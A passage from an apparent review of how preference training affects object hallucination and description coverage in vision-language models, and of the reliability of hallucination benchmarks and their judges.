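The original model named almost half of the real objects that these three models missed. But on the second COCO set, only about 40% of the kinds of object that the original named and a trained model left out were in the image, compared with 73% of everything the original named. Training was therefore more likely to remove false objects than real ones, but it still removed about two real objects for every three false ones.

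Lee added back the objects that the original model had named most confidently. This brought RLAIF-V's coverage within a point of the original's, but the share of distinct objects it named that were false rose from 8.4% to 21.6%. The original model's share was 26.9%, so RLAIF-V lost most of its improvement, and CHAIR-DPO and CSR lost almost all of theirs.

### Seeing better or saying yes less often

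Yes/no questions can help separate perception from caution. Lee used POPE, a test from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) that asks whether a given object is in the image. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model on the test's three versions, and it answered "yes" less often. Lee then raised the original model's threshold for "yes" until it said "yes" as rarely as each trained model. At that threshold, its accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's in every case. Training seems to have changed how readily all four models confirm an object, with little effect on how well they distinguish present objects from absent ones.

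RLAIF-V learned to use the image more when writing descriptions. Lee took the original model's descriptions and measured how training had changed the probability of each object word. RLAIF-V typically made words for objects missing from the image about 1,000 times less probable, and words for objects in the image about 15 times less probable. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee substituted an unrelated photograph, so it depended on the image. In the other three models, the preference for objects in the image was slight and at least as strong with the unrelated photograph, as would be expected if they had learned a rule from text alone.

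These results fit the earlier explanation of why a model can improve by checking its own claims. RLAIF-V's descriptions seem to follow more closely what the model could already detect, but there is no sign that it detects more.

Lee's study needs replication because it is a single-author preprint that covers one base model from 2023, one prompt and one way of generating text. Its main tests count named objects, so they would not detect that a model had learned to read clocks. Lee also left out POVID because training with it had not lowered coverage, so the drop in coverage in all four models partly reflects how they were chosen. The four models did not include RLHF-V.

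Early stopping may also understate what the original model can do without training. When Lee asked it for a brief description, 11.5% of its object mentions were false at 79.0% coverage, compared with 13.2% at the same coverage with early stopping. That difference could be due to chance.

### Unreliable judges and small tests

MMHal-Bench also rewards evasive answers, and Yu and colleagues had already found its text-only judge unreliable. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues reviewed a comparison of two models and disagreed with that judge in 21 of 96 cases. The judge had marked true details as false because the reference text left them out, and it had missed real hallucinations.

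Sun and colleagues reported 94% agreement between this judge and people, but one of the two models they checked was the 13B LLaVA, which hallucinated in 84% of its answers. A judge that always answered "hallucination" would have agreed with people on most of that model's answers. The benchmark may also exaggerate improvements over LLaVA, because Sun and colleagues selected questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, and any small change to the model would probably fix some of those errors.

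The choice of judge can reverse a result. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on a mixture of fixed pairs and new samples from the model, and had GPT-4o, which could see the images, judge its answers to the same questions. After this training, the model's score fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with the text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with GPT-4o.

Yes/no tests don't need a judge, but some of their labels are wrong. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 POPE answers that counted as wrong and found that about 20 of the labels were incorrect or disputable. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024) found that some models tend to agree or disagree regardless of the image, so equivalent versions of a yes/no test can give different results when worded differently. Scores and rankings on several hallucination benchmarks also changed when the tests were repeated.

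Human judges avoid some of these problems, but the test sets they score are small. MHumanEval, for example, has 146 items. If people judge two models with hallucination rates near 55% on separate samples of that size, a difference of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. Confirming the two-point advantage of dense DPO over plain DPO would take about 4,800 responses from each model. Using the same images for both models, as Yu and colleagues did, reduces that number.

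### What a fair comparison of labels would report

Amirloo and colleagues came closer than most researchers to comparing kinds of labels. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets and reported coverage alongside the usual scores.

| Training pairs | MMHal-Bench score, judge sees the image | LLaVA-Bench score | Coverage of COCO objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
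| VLFeedback (rankings by GPT-4V) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID (errors planted by GPT-4V) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |

Human corrections gave the best score for hallucination but the worst for both helpfulness and coverage. POVID and SCAPO, which rewards a model for naming real objects, both show that preference training doesn't have to reduce coverage. But the three datasets in the table differ in their images, prompts and sources of responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

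A fair comparison would use rankings and corrections of the same model's responses. For each kind of label, it would report the hallucination rate at equal coverage, with the untrained model's responses cut short as a baseline. People would also need to count errors in numbers, positions and other details, which object lists miss. For yes/no questions, Lee recommends reporting how often the model says "yes" alongside its accuracy. The comparison would also report how long annotation took for each method and whether the differences between methods are larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

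Coverage matters especially when comparing corrections with rankings. Correcting false statements doesn't add what a description leaves out, but an annotator who ranks descriptions can prefer the fuller one. Comparing the two methods by hallucination rate alone would ignore this possible advantage of rankings.
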